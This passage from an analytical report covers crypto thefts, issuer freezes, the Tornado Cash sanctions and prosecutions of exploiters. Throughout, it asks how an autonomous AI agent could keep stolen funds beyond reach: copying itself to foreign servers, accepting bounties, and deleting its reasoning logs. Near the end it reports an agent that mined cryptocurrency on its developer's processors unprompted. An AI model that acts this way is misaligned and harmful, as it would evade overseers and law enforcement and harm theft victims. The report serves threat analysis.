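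*Who Can Freeze the XRP Stolen in Bitget's $351.6 Million Hack?* (Daodu, 2026) lists the stolen assets, based on the early total, as about $157 million in XRP, $86 million in ether, $75 million in stablecoins and $13 million in a gold-backed token. About three quarters of that total was in tokens that no issuer could freeze.

The first unauthorised transfer left at 18:31 UTC. Bitget's accounting system detected a mismatch 34 minutes later, at 19:05, and its risk controls began to block withdrawals automatically, according to the Korean journalist 채 (2026) in *비트겟 해커 지갑, 사흘간 52건 이체로 1,948만 달러 이동…99%가 비트코인*. Daodu puts the detection at 18:31, but 채's later account separates the first transfer from the alarm and is probably more accurate. 채 also reports that the theft continued for nearly three hours. If that is right, the automatic block did not stop all of it.

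Tether and Circle together froze about 318,000 dollars, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great. That is 0.08 percent of the theft and 0.4 percent of the 75 million dollars in stablecoins. The exact time of the first freeze is unclear, but Bitget had said by 28 September that some assets were frozen. By then it was too late to freeze most of the stablecoins, because the thieves had swapped nearly everything into tokens without an issuer.

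The money gradually collected on Ethereum and Bitcoin. *Following the Bitget Hack* (Jones, 2026) reports that on 1 October the tracing company BitOK could still see about 88 bitcoin from one branch of the stolen funds, while other funds had gone into mixers. In late October, the tracing company Arkham valued the balance in wallets linked to the thieves at 242.5 million dollars, nearly all of it in bitcoin. This was about 63 percent of the loss, although price changes account for part of any difference. Another 78 million dollars had moved to new addresses since 15 October, and Arkham did not identify who controlled them.

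A month after the theft, tracing companies could locate most of the money, but nobody could stop it from moving. Bitget said its protection fund, worth more than $464 million, would cover the loss.

### Why the results differed

The table compares the three thefts. "Within reach" means the part of the stolen money that was at some point in a stablecoin or on a network whose operators could take it. For Bitget, it covers only the stablecoins in the early count, and the Tron transfers found later may have included more stablecoins.

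| | Drift | KelpDAO | Bitget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $285 million | $292 million | $387.5 million |
| Tokens taken | USDC and other tokens, mostly converted to USDC | rsETH, used to borrow ether | XRP, ether, stablecoins and others |
| Within reach | 81% | About 25% | About 19% |
| First alarm | While the money was crossing the bridge | Unclear | 34 minutes |
| First freeze | None known | Two to three days | Within four days |
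| Share stopped | None known | About 25% | 0.08% |
| Where the rest went | Ether, unmoved weeks later | Mostly bitcoin | Mostly bitcoin |

The share stopped is the share within reach multiplied by the fraction of it that somebody actually froze:

- Drift: 0.81 × 0 = 0
- KelpDAO: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- Bitget: 0.19 × 0.004 = 0.0008

The first number depends mainly on which tokens the thieves take and where they hold them. Even if Tether and Circle had frozen every stablecoin taken from Bitget, they would have stopped only about a fifth of the stolen funds. Circle could have stopped most of the funds stolen from Drift.

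The second number depends on the issuer's policy and on how quickly it hears about the theft. Policy is the clearest explanation for Drift, since the warning was public and the money took hours to cross. KelpDAO shows that a slow response can work if the thieves leave money where it is, but nobody can plan on thieves making that mistake.

The speed of the alarm is a weaker explanation for Bitget. Its systems detected the theft after 34 minutes, and Tether got its first warning in the Binance case after 33. But an issuer can't act on an exchange's internal alarm until somebody passes it on, and Bitget may have taken longer to do that. TRM runs a network for passing on such alerts. It warns more than 30 exchanges and other platforms when flagged money reaches one of them, but it can't help with money that never reaches a member.

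The amount stolen probably mattered too, because the Bitget thieves had far fewer stablecoins to sell. The Binance thieves ran out of time to sell all of theirs, but they still sold 325 million USDT, more than four times the total stablecoins in Bitget's early count.

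## Sanctions on software: Tornado Cash and services that refuse to block

After the Drift theft, Circle said it would freeze tokens only under a legal duty, such as the one a sanctions listing creates. A listing is one of the faster ways to create that duty because a government can issue one without going to court first. But a listing has an effect only if it reaches somebody who can carry it out. In 2022 the US Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a program nobody can switch off. In October 2026 the FBI asked the people who run THORChain, the swapping service, to block the Binance thieves' addresses.

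### Who has to obey a listing

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) explained its sanctions rules to crypto companies in a 2021 guide. The rules apply to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, to everyone inside the United States, and to companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. Under the Cuba, Iran and North Korea sanctions programmes, they also apply to some foreign companies that Americans own or control. Most programmes forbid other foreigners from causing Americans to break the rules.

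Anyone in these groups who holds tokens in which a listed party has an interest must block those tokens. They must deny everyone access to the tokens, report them to OFAC within ten business days, and report them again every year. The duty applies even if the listed party uses a name or address that is not on the list. A company also counts as blocked if listed parties together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed.

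Civil liability for sanctions violations is generally strict, so OFAC can fine a company for dealing with a listed party even if the company did not know it was doing so and had no reason to know. In deciding how to handle a violation, OFAC considers the quality of the company's compliance programme and how the company responded. Reporting the violation voluntarily can halve the base penalty. A company therefore gains nothing by failing to check who it deals with, and has a good reason to pay for screening.

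OFAC has published some of the crypto addresses belonging to listed parties since 2018, according to Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021). Exchanges can compare deposits with these addresses, and tracing companies can look for others with the same owner. Tether's policy is to freeze the listed addresses. Traders outside US law also have a reason to avoid tokens from a listed address, because they may later want to sell to an exchange that would block those tokens.

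### 344 million dollars at two addresses

In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million of USDT at two addresses, in coordination with OFAC and US police. FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* reports that the US government shared information that helped identify the addresses. Tether said the addresses had ties to unlawful activity. FXStreet does not name the holder.

By then Tether had frozen 4.4 billion dollars in total, and these two addresses held about 8 percent of it. They averaged 172 million dollars each, far more than most frozen addresses. The holder had kept the money in a token that its issuer could freeze, and the authorities found it before the holder moved it.

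The order of events probably helped. Once a listing is published, a listed holder who reads it before exchanges do can try to sell. If the sanctions office first tells the issuer privately, the issuer can freeze the tokens before the holder has any warning.

Chainalysis estimates, as cited by FXStreet, that illicit crypto addresses received more than 154 billion dollars in 2025, up 161 percent from the year before, mainly because of payments to sanctioned entities. Such a rise can come partly from governments sanctioning parties that already handled large sums, but the estimate also shows that sanctions don't stop people outside their reach from paying a sanctioned party. At least 84 percent of the illicit volume was in stablecoins, so issuers could in principle have frozen much of it.

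### A mixer without an operator

Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts on Ethereum and several other blockchains. A user pays a fixed amount into a pool, such as 1 or 100 ether, and can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. To withdraw, the user supplies a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows mathematically that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, so an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right depositor. Users have less privacy when others leave the pool.

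In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers made its contracts unchangeable. After that nobody, including the developers, could remove the contracts or block a user.

OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. It alleged that criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which could not be changed. OFAC had never before listed a smart contract that holds users' funds without a company controlling them.

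### How much the listing reduced use

*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 230 users withdrew 48,900 ether from Tornado Cash on the day the sanctions were announced, and that daily deposits then fell by about 83 percent. However, 487 addresses still deposited 47,000 ether, worth about 63 million dollars, between the announcement and 1 October.

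Brownworth and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed Tornado Cash's Ethereum pools until December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions listing to 307 after it, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72 percent. They point out that even perfect compliance would not have brought use to zero, because the rules mostly apply to Americans.

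*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a larger drop, with Tornado Cash activity on three blockchains falling by more than 90 percent within a month and not recovering by June 2025. But its starting point for Ethereum, an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week, does not fit its total of 201,751 Ethereum deposits. At that rate, the pools would have reached the total in 53 weeks, and they had been running for more than two and a half years before the listing. The New York averages fit the total well, so 72 percent is the safer estimate for Ethereum.

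The two studies also differ on the money left in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that it recovered during 2023 and passed its earlier level in every Ethereum pool except the largest. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months, and kept shrinking, but their own counts of deposits and withdrawals up to June 2025 imply a smaller loss. The last two columns of the table are deposits minus withdrawals.

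| Ethereum pool | Deposits | Withdrawals | Deposits still inside | Ether still inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 35,379 | 31,240 | 4,139 | 414 |
| 1 ether | 66,211 | 63,267 | 2,944 | 2,944 |
| 10 ether | 60,073 | 58,542 | 1,531 | 15,310 |
| 100 ether | 40,088 | 38,794 | 1,294 | 129,400 |
| Total | 201,751 | 191,843 | 9,908 | 148,068 |

Tornado Cash had lost most of its traffic, but it still worked and held plenty of money. Its balance was about 148,000 ether, down roughly a quarter from 200,000.

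The code had not changed, so people's actions must have caused the drop in use. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions with the listed addresses. Cristodaro and colleagues add that major wallet programs disabled access or displayed warnings, and some companies that pass transactions to the blockchain refused to handle Tornado Cash transactions. Use fell nearly as sharply on the two blockchains with weaker ties to US companies, perhaps because the same wallet programs serve all three. Cristodaro and colleagues could not see how many users had moved to other services, and they had no similar, unsanctioned mixer for comparison.

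The companies and individuals who assemble Ethereum's ledger were less cooperative. Specialists called block builders choose most of the transactions in each new batch, and twelve of them built 79 percent of the batches that Brownworth and colleagues studied. Using Tornado Cash would have become much harder if all twelve had refused its transactions, but the share of batches that included such transactions generally rose after the listing. An earlier study that Brownworth and colleagues cite found that Tornado Cash transactions were delayed by only seconds.

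In August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the listing, and some large builders then began to refuse Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders were left producing more than half of the batches that included these transactions. Such batches paid lower fees on average than others, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the remaining builders acted on principle rather than for money. But a network designed to resist censorship had come to depend heavily on two builders, and a clearer legal threat might have led them to refuse too.

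### The court ruling and the delisting

Six Tornado Cash users had brought the Texas case against the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. They relied on the wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The users argued that the contracts were not property.

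The Texas judge disagreed. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the judge treated the group that runs Tornado Cash as an entity with an interest in the contracts, because the contracts earned it revenue. On this view, the contracts resembled vending machines, which make sales without an attendant.

On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. As Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, the court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the unchangeable contracts, so nobody owned them. The court noted that even the North Korean thieves could withdraw their money while the listing was in force. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*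 (2025), the court answered the vending machine argument by pointing out that a vending machine has an owner.

OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services, but the court held that Tornado Cash's code was neither. It reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, and a user of Tornado Cash deals only with code. It also held that a service requires human effort, so the code was only a tool for providing one. The judges accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in stopping money laundering, but said that Congress would have to change the law.

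The ruling does not clearly cover smart contracts that somebody can still change, such as those behind USDT and USDC. The court also did not decide whether OFAC could list the group around Tornado Cash as an entity.

A Texas court ordered the Treasury to reverse the listing in January 2025, as The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) reports, and the Treasury removed it on 21 March. According to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the Treasury presented the removal as discretionary and cited "novel legal and policy issues". It did not appeal, so the Supreme Court could not settle the question nationwide.

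Ordinary users did not return to Tornado Cash in large numbers, at least in the three months of data that Cristodaro and colleagues had after the delisting. Thieves seem to have been less hesitant to use it. Sypalo and Syrotin (2026), in *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, a report from the tracing company Global Ledger, found that Tornado Cash accounted for about 74 percent of tracked mixer use in thefts in the second half of 2025 and 70 percent in the first half of 2026, when its nearest rival had 27.5 percent.

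Both figures date from after the delisting, so they cannot show whether the delisting increased Tornado Cash's share. They also count cases rather than money, and bridges were a more common route than mixers. But they show that Tornado Cash was still the thieves' preferred mixer after two and a half years of sanctions. The listing may have deterred law-abiding users more than criminals, who were already breaking the law.

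### The developers

In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's developers, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of laundering money and violating sanctions.

Storm was tried after the delisting, so the end of the sanctions did not protect the developers from criminal charges. The split verdict suggests jurors found it easier to see Storm as part of an unlicensed business than as a partner of the criminals who used it.

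Mixers with an operator are a more familiar target for prosecutors. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixing service called Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The court also found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Imprisoning the operator can shut down such a service, whereas Tornado Cash's contracts keep running even if its developers are in prison.

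### THORChain's answer to the FBI

THORChain is harder to classify than either mixer. It runs on a network of computers, called nodes, that people have to keep running. The FBI's notice of 31 October 2026 on the Binance theft asked these node operators by name to block the thieves' transactions. TRM's Ari Redbord told Reuters that singling out a service in this way was "pretty extraordinary", AsiaOne reports.

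Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, replied that evening that node operators had no information beyond what was already public, according to 品傳媒's *川普：若證實北韓犯下幣安駭案將與北韓交涉 THORChain回應FBI封鎖呼籲* (2026). The FBI had published the addresses itself and wanted the operators to stop the transactions. Barraford's reply would be a good answer to a request for customer records, but it did not address stopping the transactions.

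THORChain, which describes itself as decentralised, does not block transactions or check identities. Barraford defended this on principle in a video posted on 26 November. He said that 98 percent of trading on THORChain served people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty", and that if it shut down, criminals would exchange their crypto somewhere else.

The 98 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the Binance theft. The thieves had moved at least 600 million dollars through THORChain in four weeks. If that was only 2 percent of its trading, THORChain would have had to handle at least 30 billion dollars in the same period. Barraford may have had a longer period in mind.

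He is probably right that the thieves would go elsewhere, but if they have to use a smaller market, they are likely to get a worse price.

Decentralisation is a weaker excuse for THORChain than for Tornado Cash. People run its nodes, earn money from its swaps and choose which software to use, and Barraford speaks for it under his own name. The network can also halt trading. Sypalo and Syrotin describe a theft of 10.7 million dollars from THORChain itself in the first half of 2026, in which automatic monitoring stopped trading within minutes. A complete halt would interrupt every honest customer, which refusing particular addresses would not, but it shows that the operators have built controls to protect THORChain's own money.

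The FBI's notice was a request and carried no penalty. The operators could still face legal trouble, because US sanctions already block the North Korean government's property, whether or not OFAC has listed a particular address. An American who runs a node and processes a payment of that government's money might be liable without knowing whose money it was. Brownworth and colleagues caution that the legal boundaries are largely untested for people who only help to run a network. The Fifth Circuit's ruling would probably protect THORChain less than it protected Tornado Cash, because people keep THORChain running.

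### Listing an AI agent

The Tornado Cash contracts worked the same way after the listing, but people and companies who feared fines, prosecution or damage to their reputation changed their behaviour. If Rohlf is right that the risk of arrest would not deter an AI agent, a listing would not deter one either. But unlike fixed code, an agent could respond to a listing, for instance by selling its stablecoins as soon as the announcement appeared.

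It is unclear whether OFAC could list an agent under the same law. The agent's tokens would qualify as property more easily than the contracts, because whoever holds a wallet's key can stop others from using the tokens in it. A foreign country or foreign national must also have an interest in the tokens, which is a harder condition to meet. Tokens that an agent managed for a foreign company would meet it, but the tokens of an agent that nobody owned or directed might not. The Fifth Circuit treated software as a tool, which suggests that a court would look for a person who owned or directed the agent, though there might not be one.

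This doubt would matter more for USDC than for USDT, because Circle's written policy is to wait until the law compels it to act, and Tether's is not. An agent holding USDC might therefore benefit if the law is unclear.

Listing only addresses would also be weaker than listing a person. When OFAC lists a person, it blocks everything that person owns, including wallets it has not found. If OFAC could list only an agent's known addresses, the listing would not cover a new address until somebody traced money to it and OFAC added it.

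Strict liability would help close this gap. A US server company that accepted tokens from a listed party could face a fine even if it did not know that its customer was a program, so it would have a reason to screen payments from any customer. A foreign server company with no American business would face less risk of a fine. THORChain could swap an agent's tokens for others without checking who held them, but it does not sell computing power. The agent would still need a supplier willing to take the new tokens, and that supplier would be a person or company that some government could punish.

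## Individual exploiters: who was caught, who gave the money back and who kept it

North Korea's hackers have a government that protects them and brokers who know them. An AI agent acting for itself would have neither, so people who exploit crypto software alone or with one partner are a closer comparison. Some held tens of millions of dollars for years before police found them. Others returned nearly everything within weeks, and three defendants convinced American judges that prosecutors had not proved a fraud.

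### Found years later

Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016 and took 119,754 bitcoin, worth about 71 million dollars at the time. He and his wife, Heather Morgan, laundered part of it and left most untouched. According to the court filing that accompanied their arrest in February 2022, investigators identified the couple partly by following some of the coins to exchange accounts in their real names. Investigators also searched Lichtenstein's cloud storage under a warrant and decrypted a file that listed addresses and their keys. They used those keys to seize about 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth 3.6 billion dollars. In November 2024 a judge sentenced Lichtenstein to five years in prison and Morgan to 18 months.

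In 2012 James Zhong used a flaw in the withdrawal system of Silk Road, an illegal online market, to take about 50,000 bitcoin. Agents searched his home in Georgia in November 2021 and found the keys to most of it, some of them on a small computer in a popcorn tin. CNBC later reported that investigators had identified him because he sent about $800 worth of bitcoin to an exchange that had his name on record. Zhong pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

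A jury decided a more recent case in October 2026. In April 2021, Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, exploited two errors in the code of Uranium Finance, a crypto exchange run by smart contracts. The US Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million* puts the first theft at about 1.4 million dollars and the second, twenty days later, at 53.3 million. Uranium had to close. Spalletta put money through Tornado Cash and bought collectibles. Prosecutors listed six purchases costing almost 3.8 million dollars, including 500,000 for a Magic: The Gathering card and 137,500 for a piece of fabric that came from the Wright brothers' aeroplane and had been to the Moon.

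In February 2025 law enforcement seized crypto worth about $31 million that they connected to Uranium. Spalletta surrendered 13 months later. The Justice Department did not explain how investigators first identified him, but the purchases made him easier to trace. The crypto investigator ZachXBT had publicly linked the Uranium money to rare Magic cards in December 2023.

Prosecutors also showed the jury a chat in which Spalletta told an acquaintance that he "did a crypto heist". His lawyers argued that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. The jury convicted him on both counts after about two hours, as Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports. He faces up to 10 years in prison for computer fraud and up to 20 for money laundering.

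Police moved faster against Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer who in July 2022 took about 9 million dollars from Crema Finance and, a few weeks later, 3.6 million from Nirvana Finance. They arrested him a year later. Prosecutors said that after the Crema theft he had searched online for defence lawyers, his criminal liability and ways to leave the country. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to three years in prison in April 2024.

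Extradition can add years to a case. US prosecutors indicted Alexander Gurevich in 2023 over about 2.9 million dollars taken from the Nomad bridge. Israel arrested him in May 2025, and he first appeared in a California court on 30 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Israeli national faces US charges over $2.9 million crypto theft*. His case has not yet gone to trial.

### Giving the money back

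In August 2021 somebody took about 610 million dollars from Poly Network, another bridge. Tether froze 33 million of it within hours, and the security company SlowMist announced that it had found the thief's email and IP addresses. The thief began returning the money the next day and within two weeks had returned almost all that Tether had not frozen. In messages attached to blockchain transactions, the thief claimed to have done it for fun and to have always planned to return the money. Nobody can check that claim, and a thief who feared exposure would have had good reason to make it.

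The lending platform Euler lost about 197 million dollars to a thief in March 2023. It offered to let the thief keep 10 percent, then offered a million dollars for information leading to an arrest. Over the next three weeks the thief returned everything Euler considered recoverable and apologised in blockchain messages. Most of this money was in ether or in a stablecoin without a freeze function, so no issuer could have frozen it. Remorse or fear of arrest explains the return better than fear of a freeze does.

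Other exploiters negotiated to keep a share of what they took. Such a share is often called a bug bounty, a term that normally means a reward a company pays someone for reporting a flaw. Spalletta kept about 386,000 dollars, or 28 percent of what he took in the first Uranium theft. Ahmed's deal with Crema let him keep about 1.5 million dollars, or 17 percent. Avraham Eisenberg took about 110 million dollars from the trading platform Mango Markets in October 2022 and returned roughly 67 million after its token holders voted to let him keep the rest.

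All three men faced prosecution anyway. Uranium had agreed that Spalletta would not be prosecuted, according to The Record's *US indicts Maryland man*, but a victim cannot promise that for the government. The Record also writes that Uranium approached Spalletta first, whereas prosecutors say he extorted the agreement and call the bounty a sham. The deal worked out badly for Uranium, because Spalletta came back within three weeks and took nearly 40 times as much.

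A simple calculation shows why a human might accept a small bounty that an AI agent would refuse. Let S be the sum stolen, b the share offered as a bounty, f the share the thief expects to lose to freezes and seizures, c the cost of laundering what is left, and L the value the thief places on avoiding prison. If the thief believes that a deal removes the risk of prison, returning the money is the better choice when

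b × S > (1 − f) × (1 − c) × S − L

For a human who fears arrest, L can be larger than everything else in the formula, so they may return the money even without a bounty. If Rohlf is right that arrest would not deter an agent, L is zero for an agent and only the money matters. Helpers in the North Korean job schemes took up to 14 percent, which is a rough guide to c. The table uses that figure and two values of f from earlier thefts.

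| What the agent holds | Expected loss (f) | Smallest bounty worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Ether, with losses like those in the Bybit theft | 5% | 82% |
| USDT, with losses like those in the Binance theft | 72% | 24% |

If laundering costs 14 percent, Euler's offer of 10 percent would appeal to such an agent only if it expected to lose more than 88 percent of the money. This estimate leaves out the extra value of money the agent can spend openly, which would make a bounty somewhat more attractive. It also leaves out the possibility that an agent might return money because its developer had trained it not to steal, though an agent trained that way would be less likely to take the money in the first place.

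### When exploiting a flaw is not fraud

Wire fraud, the US charge for cheating people over electronic communications, requires a false statement or promise that matters to the victim's decision. People who exploit a smart contract often make no statement and instead send the program instructions that it accepts, which has given several of them a defence.

Eisenberg pushed up the price of Mango's own token and borrowed against it. Soon afterwards he came forward and publicly called this a "highly profitable trading strategy", according to Cryptonewz's *Judge Overturns Key Convictions in $110M Mango Markets Crypto Case*. Police arrested him in Puerto Rico that December, and a New York jury convicted him in April 2024. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated his other two convictions, for commodities fraud and manipulation, leaving prosecutors to decide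 whether to retry him on those charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

Much of the ruling concerned whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right district, which has to be one where an essential part of the crime took place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors relied on two links to New York. Manhattan staff at a company working for AscendEX, an exchange Eisenberg had used, helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried unsuccessfully to withdraw Mango tokens. The judge found that neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg did.

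On wire fraud, the judge went further and found that Eisenberg had made no false statement. The government had argued that the word "borrow" on Mango's website made the transaction deceptive, since Eisenberg never meant to repay. But the judge thought the button could have had any other label, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, and Mango had no rule or promise for Eisenberg to break.

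The ruling does not make everything a program permits lawful. The judge found enough evidence of manipulation to support the commodities charges if prosecutors had brought them in the right place. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Mango's design could not excuse what Eisenberg did to prices on other trading platforms. Eisenberg did not go free, because he was already serving a sentence of about four years for possessing child pornography, according to Moneyoval's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Overturned in Landmark Mango Markets Case*.

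The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno won a clearer victory. In April 2023 they used a bug in software that most Ethereum operators run to take 25 million dollars from trading bots in about 12 seconds. Their trial ended in November 2025 with a divided jury, and prosecutors sought a second trial. At a 2026 hearing, a defence lawyer argued that the case resembled Eisenberg's, DL News reported. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026.

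Judge Clarke found that the brothers had made no material false statement and had not traded on a regulated market whose rules forbade their conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She stressed that she was not deciding whether they had behaved morally or broken a law they were not charged under.

That last qualification matters because a jury had convicted Spalletta six weeks earlier for exploiting flaws in code, in a case prosecutors built on computer fraud instead of wire fraud. His lawyers argued that he had not "damaged" Uranium in the legal sense, according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*, but the jury disagreed. Prosecutors may therefore respond to Clarke's ruling by choosing a different charge.

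Whether an AI agent's trade counts as exploiting or stealing would mainly affect what other people could do with its tokens. Money laundering requires proceeds of a crime, so the laundering charge against the Peraire-Buenos failed together with the fraud charge. If a court takes the same view of an agent's trade, police have weaker grounds to seize the profits and issuers have weaker grounds to keep them frozen. But Tether can freeze tokens within an hour on suspicion, and the brothers waited more than three and a half years for their acquittal. An agent with no other savings would run out of money for its servers long before then.

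### Andean Medjedovic

Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian, has so far avoided trial. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* accuses him of taking about 65 million dollars, with about 16.5 million coming from Indexed Finance in 2021 and about 48.8 million from KyberSwap in November 2023. The charges include wire fraud and computer hacking, and the rulings for Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos might help him with the fraud charge but not the hacking charge. He is also charged with attempted extortion because he allegedly demanded control of KyberSwap in return for part of the money.

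Dutch investigators connected the second theft to a hotel in The Hague, according to Particle.news' *Andean Medjedovic Vanishes From Serbian Custody During Extradition*. Medjedovic left Amsterdam on a flight towards Kuwait two weeks before the Netherlands issued a European arrest warrant on 11 December 2023. Serbian police arrested him in Belgrade in August 2024.

Accounts of how he left custody conflict. Particle.news reports that he disappeared during the extradition proceedings, while Coinlive reports that a Serbian court refused to send him to the Netherlands and released him. The IRS's *Canadian national charged with stealing approximately $65 million in cryptocurrency* (2025) described him as at large in February 2025. Detektor's *Canadian Crypto Fugitive Slips Dragnet in Serbia, Surfaces in Bosnia* (2026), which draws on the Belgrade court papers, places him in Bosnia.

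Four governments have known his name for some time, so identifying him was not enough. He has needed a country that would not hand him over, and Coinlive reports that he allegedly travelled on a false Slovak passport. An agent would need neither, because instead of crossing a border it would copy itself to a server in another country. Investigators would then have to persuade a company there to switch the server off.

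He has had more trouble moving the money. Prosecutors allege that when a bridge blocked some of his transfers, he agreed to pay an undercover agent posing as a software developer to release about 500,000 dollars. An AI agent looking for a broker or a helper would also risk dealing with an undercover agent, and it could not meet the person first.

### Which mistakes an AI agent could make

The table lists what exposed these people or put pressure on them. For those who returned the money, the second column shows how long they took to return it. For Spalletta and Medjedovic, the column counts from the later theft.

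| Person | Time until arrest, search or return | Link or pressure | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Morgan | 5½ years | Exchange accounts in real names; keys in cloud storage | A helper's account; keys on a rented server |
| Zhong | 9 years | A small payment to an exchange that knew his name | A helper's account |
| Spalletta | Nearly 5 years | A written boast; rare collectibles | Logs; payments for computing |
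| Ahmed | 1 year | Fear of arrest, seen in his web searches | No fear, but possibly logged searches |
| Poly Network thief | 2 weeks | A partial freeze; a claim to have identified the thief | The freeze |
| Euler thief | 3 weeks | A reward for information | None, unless people help the agent |
| Eisenberg | 11 weeks | A public announcement | None, unless the agent makes one |
| Medjedovic | 8½ months | A hotel | The location of its server |

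The most damaging link to Zhong and the Bitfinex couple was an exchange account in the thief's own name. An agent could not make this mistake by itself, because any account it used would belong to a helper or to a victim of identity theft. Investigators who traced the money to that account would find a person who could perhaps tell them about the agent, but who might know it only through messages.

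An agent's wallet key is a better target, because the agent must store it somewhere it can reach, most likely on the machine it runs on or another rented one. A server company or the police could copy the key without the agent's cooperation. Lichtenstein had encrypted his file, but an agent that had to make payments at any hour would need constant access to its key or the means to decrypt it.

An agent would have little reason to boast to a friend, but agents based on language models usually write out their plans and reasoning as they work, and whoever runs the model can often keep that text. If an agent reaches its model over the internet, the model's developer may have a fuller record of the theft than Spalletta's chats contained. An agent running its own copy of a model on a rented server could delete its records if it thought to.

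An AI agent has no real equivalent to the collectibles. Spalletta's 3.8 million dollars would run about 430 copies of an agent for a year at a dollar an hour, and the payments for computing would look like those of many ordinary customers. But unlike a collector, who can stop buying cards once an investigator starts asking about them, an agent has to keep paying its server company to keep running.

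Somebody also has to start an agent, and that person may have used a real name, a bank card or a home internet connection to do it. If the agent began as a company's or a hobbyist's project, people would have been involved with it before its first theft. Spalletta's question about whose fingers were on the keyboard would then be awkward to answer, because the person investigators found might not have known about the theft. Arresting that person would not necessarily stop the agent.

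### The exploiters nobody has named

These cases are a poor guide to an exploiter's chances of getting away with it, because court records cover only people investigators identified. Someone who never used an exchange account, made no conspicuous purchases and told nobody will not appear in them. The records probably overrepresent careless people and those within reach of American police.

Public totals give a sense of scale but don't show what share of exploiters are caught. The US Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged* (2025) says that its computer crime section had secured the convictions of more than 180 cybercriminals since 2020, or about 32 a year. That figure covers every type of cybercrime and leaves out cases brought by other prosecutors. The data site DefiLlama counted nearly 70 crypto exploits in the second quarter of 2026, a record, according to a headline published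 alongside Cointelegraph's *Who is Andean Medjedovic, the alleged $48M KyberSwap hacker?*.

Dividing one number by the other would be misleading even if both covered the same crimes. Ahmed, Spalletta and allegedly Medjedovic each carried out two exploits, so in their cases there are fewer exploiters than exploits, but in the Nomad theft people using hundreds of addresses copied a single attack. North Korean groups also carried out some of the exploits but account for almost none of the convictions.

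Any such share would also rise with time. Police took five years to arrest Spalletta and nine to search Zhong's home, so some of the people behind the thefts of 2026 may not face charges until the 2030s. The ledger will still show the thefts, and tracing companies may have better labels by then. A human thief therefore has reason to worry for years, but an agent that needed only to keep one copy running could pay for nine years of computing with about $79,000.

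## AI agents that have held or sought money

AI agents have a much shorter history with money than human thieves, and most of it comes from laboratory tests. Researchers have tested whether agents can pass identity checks, buy computing power and steal from simulated smart contracts. Outside these tests, one agent mined cryptocurrency on its developer's processors without being told to, and several others have held wallets that their developers gave them.

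### Tests of identity checks and buying computing power

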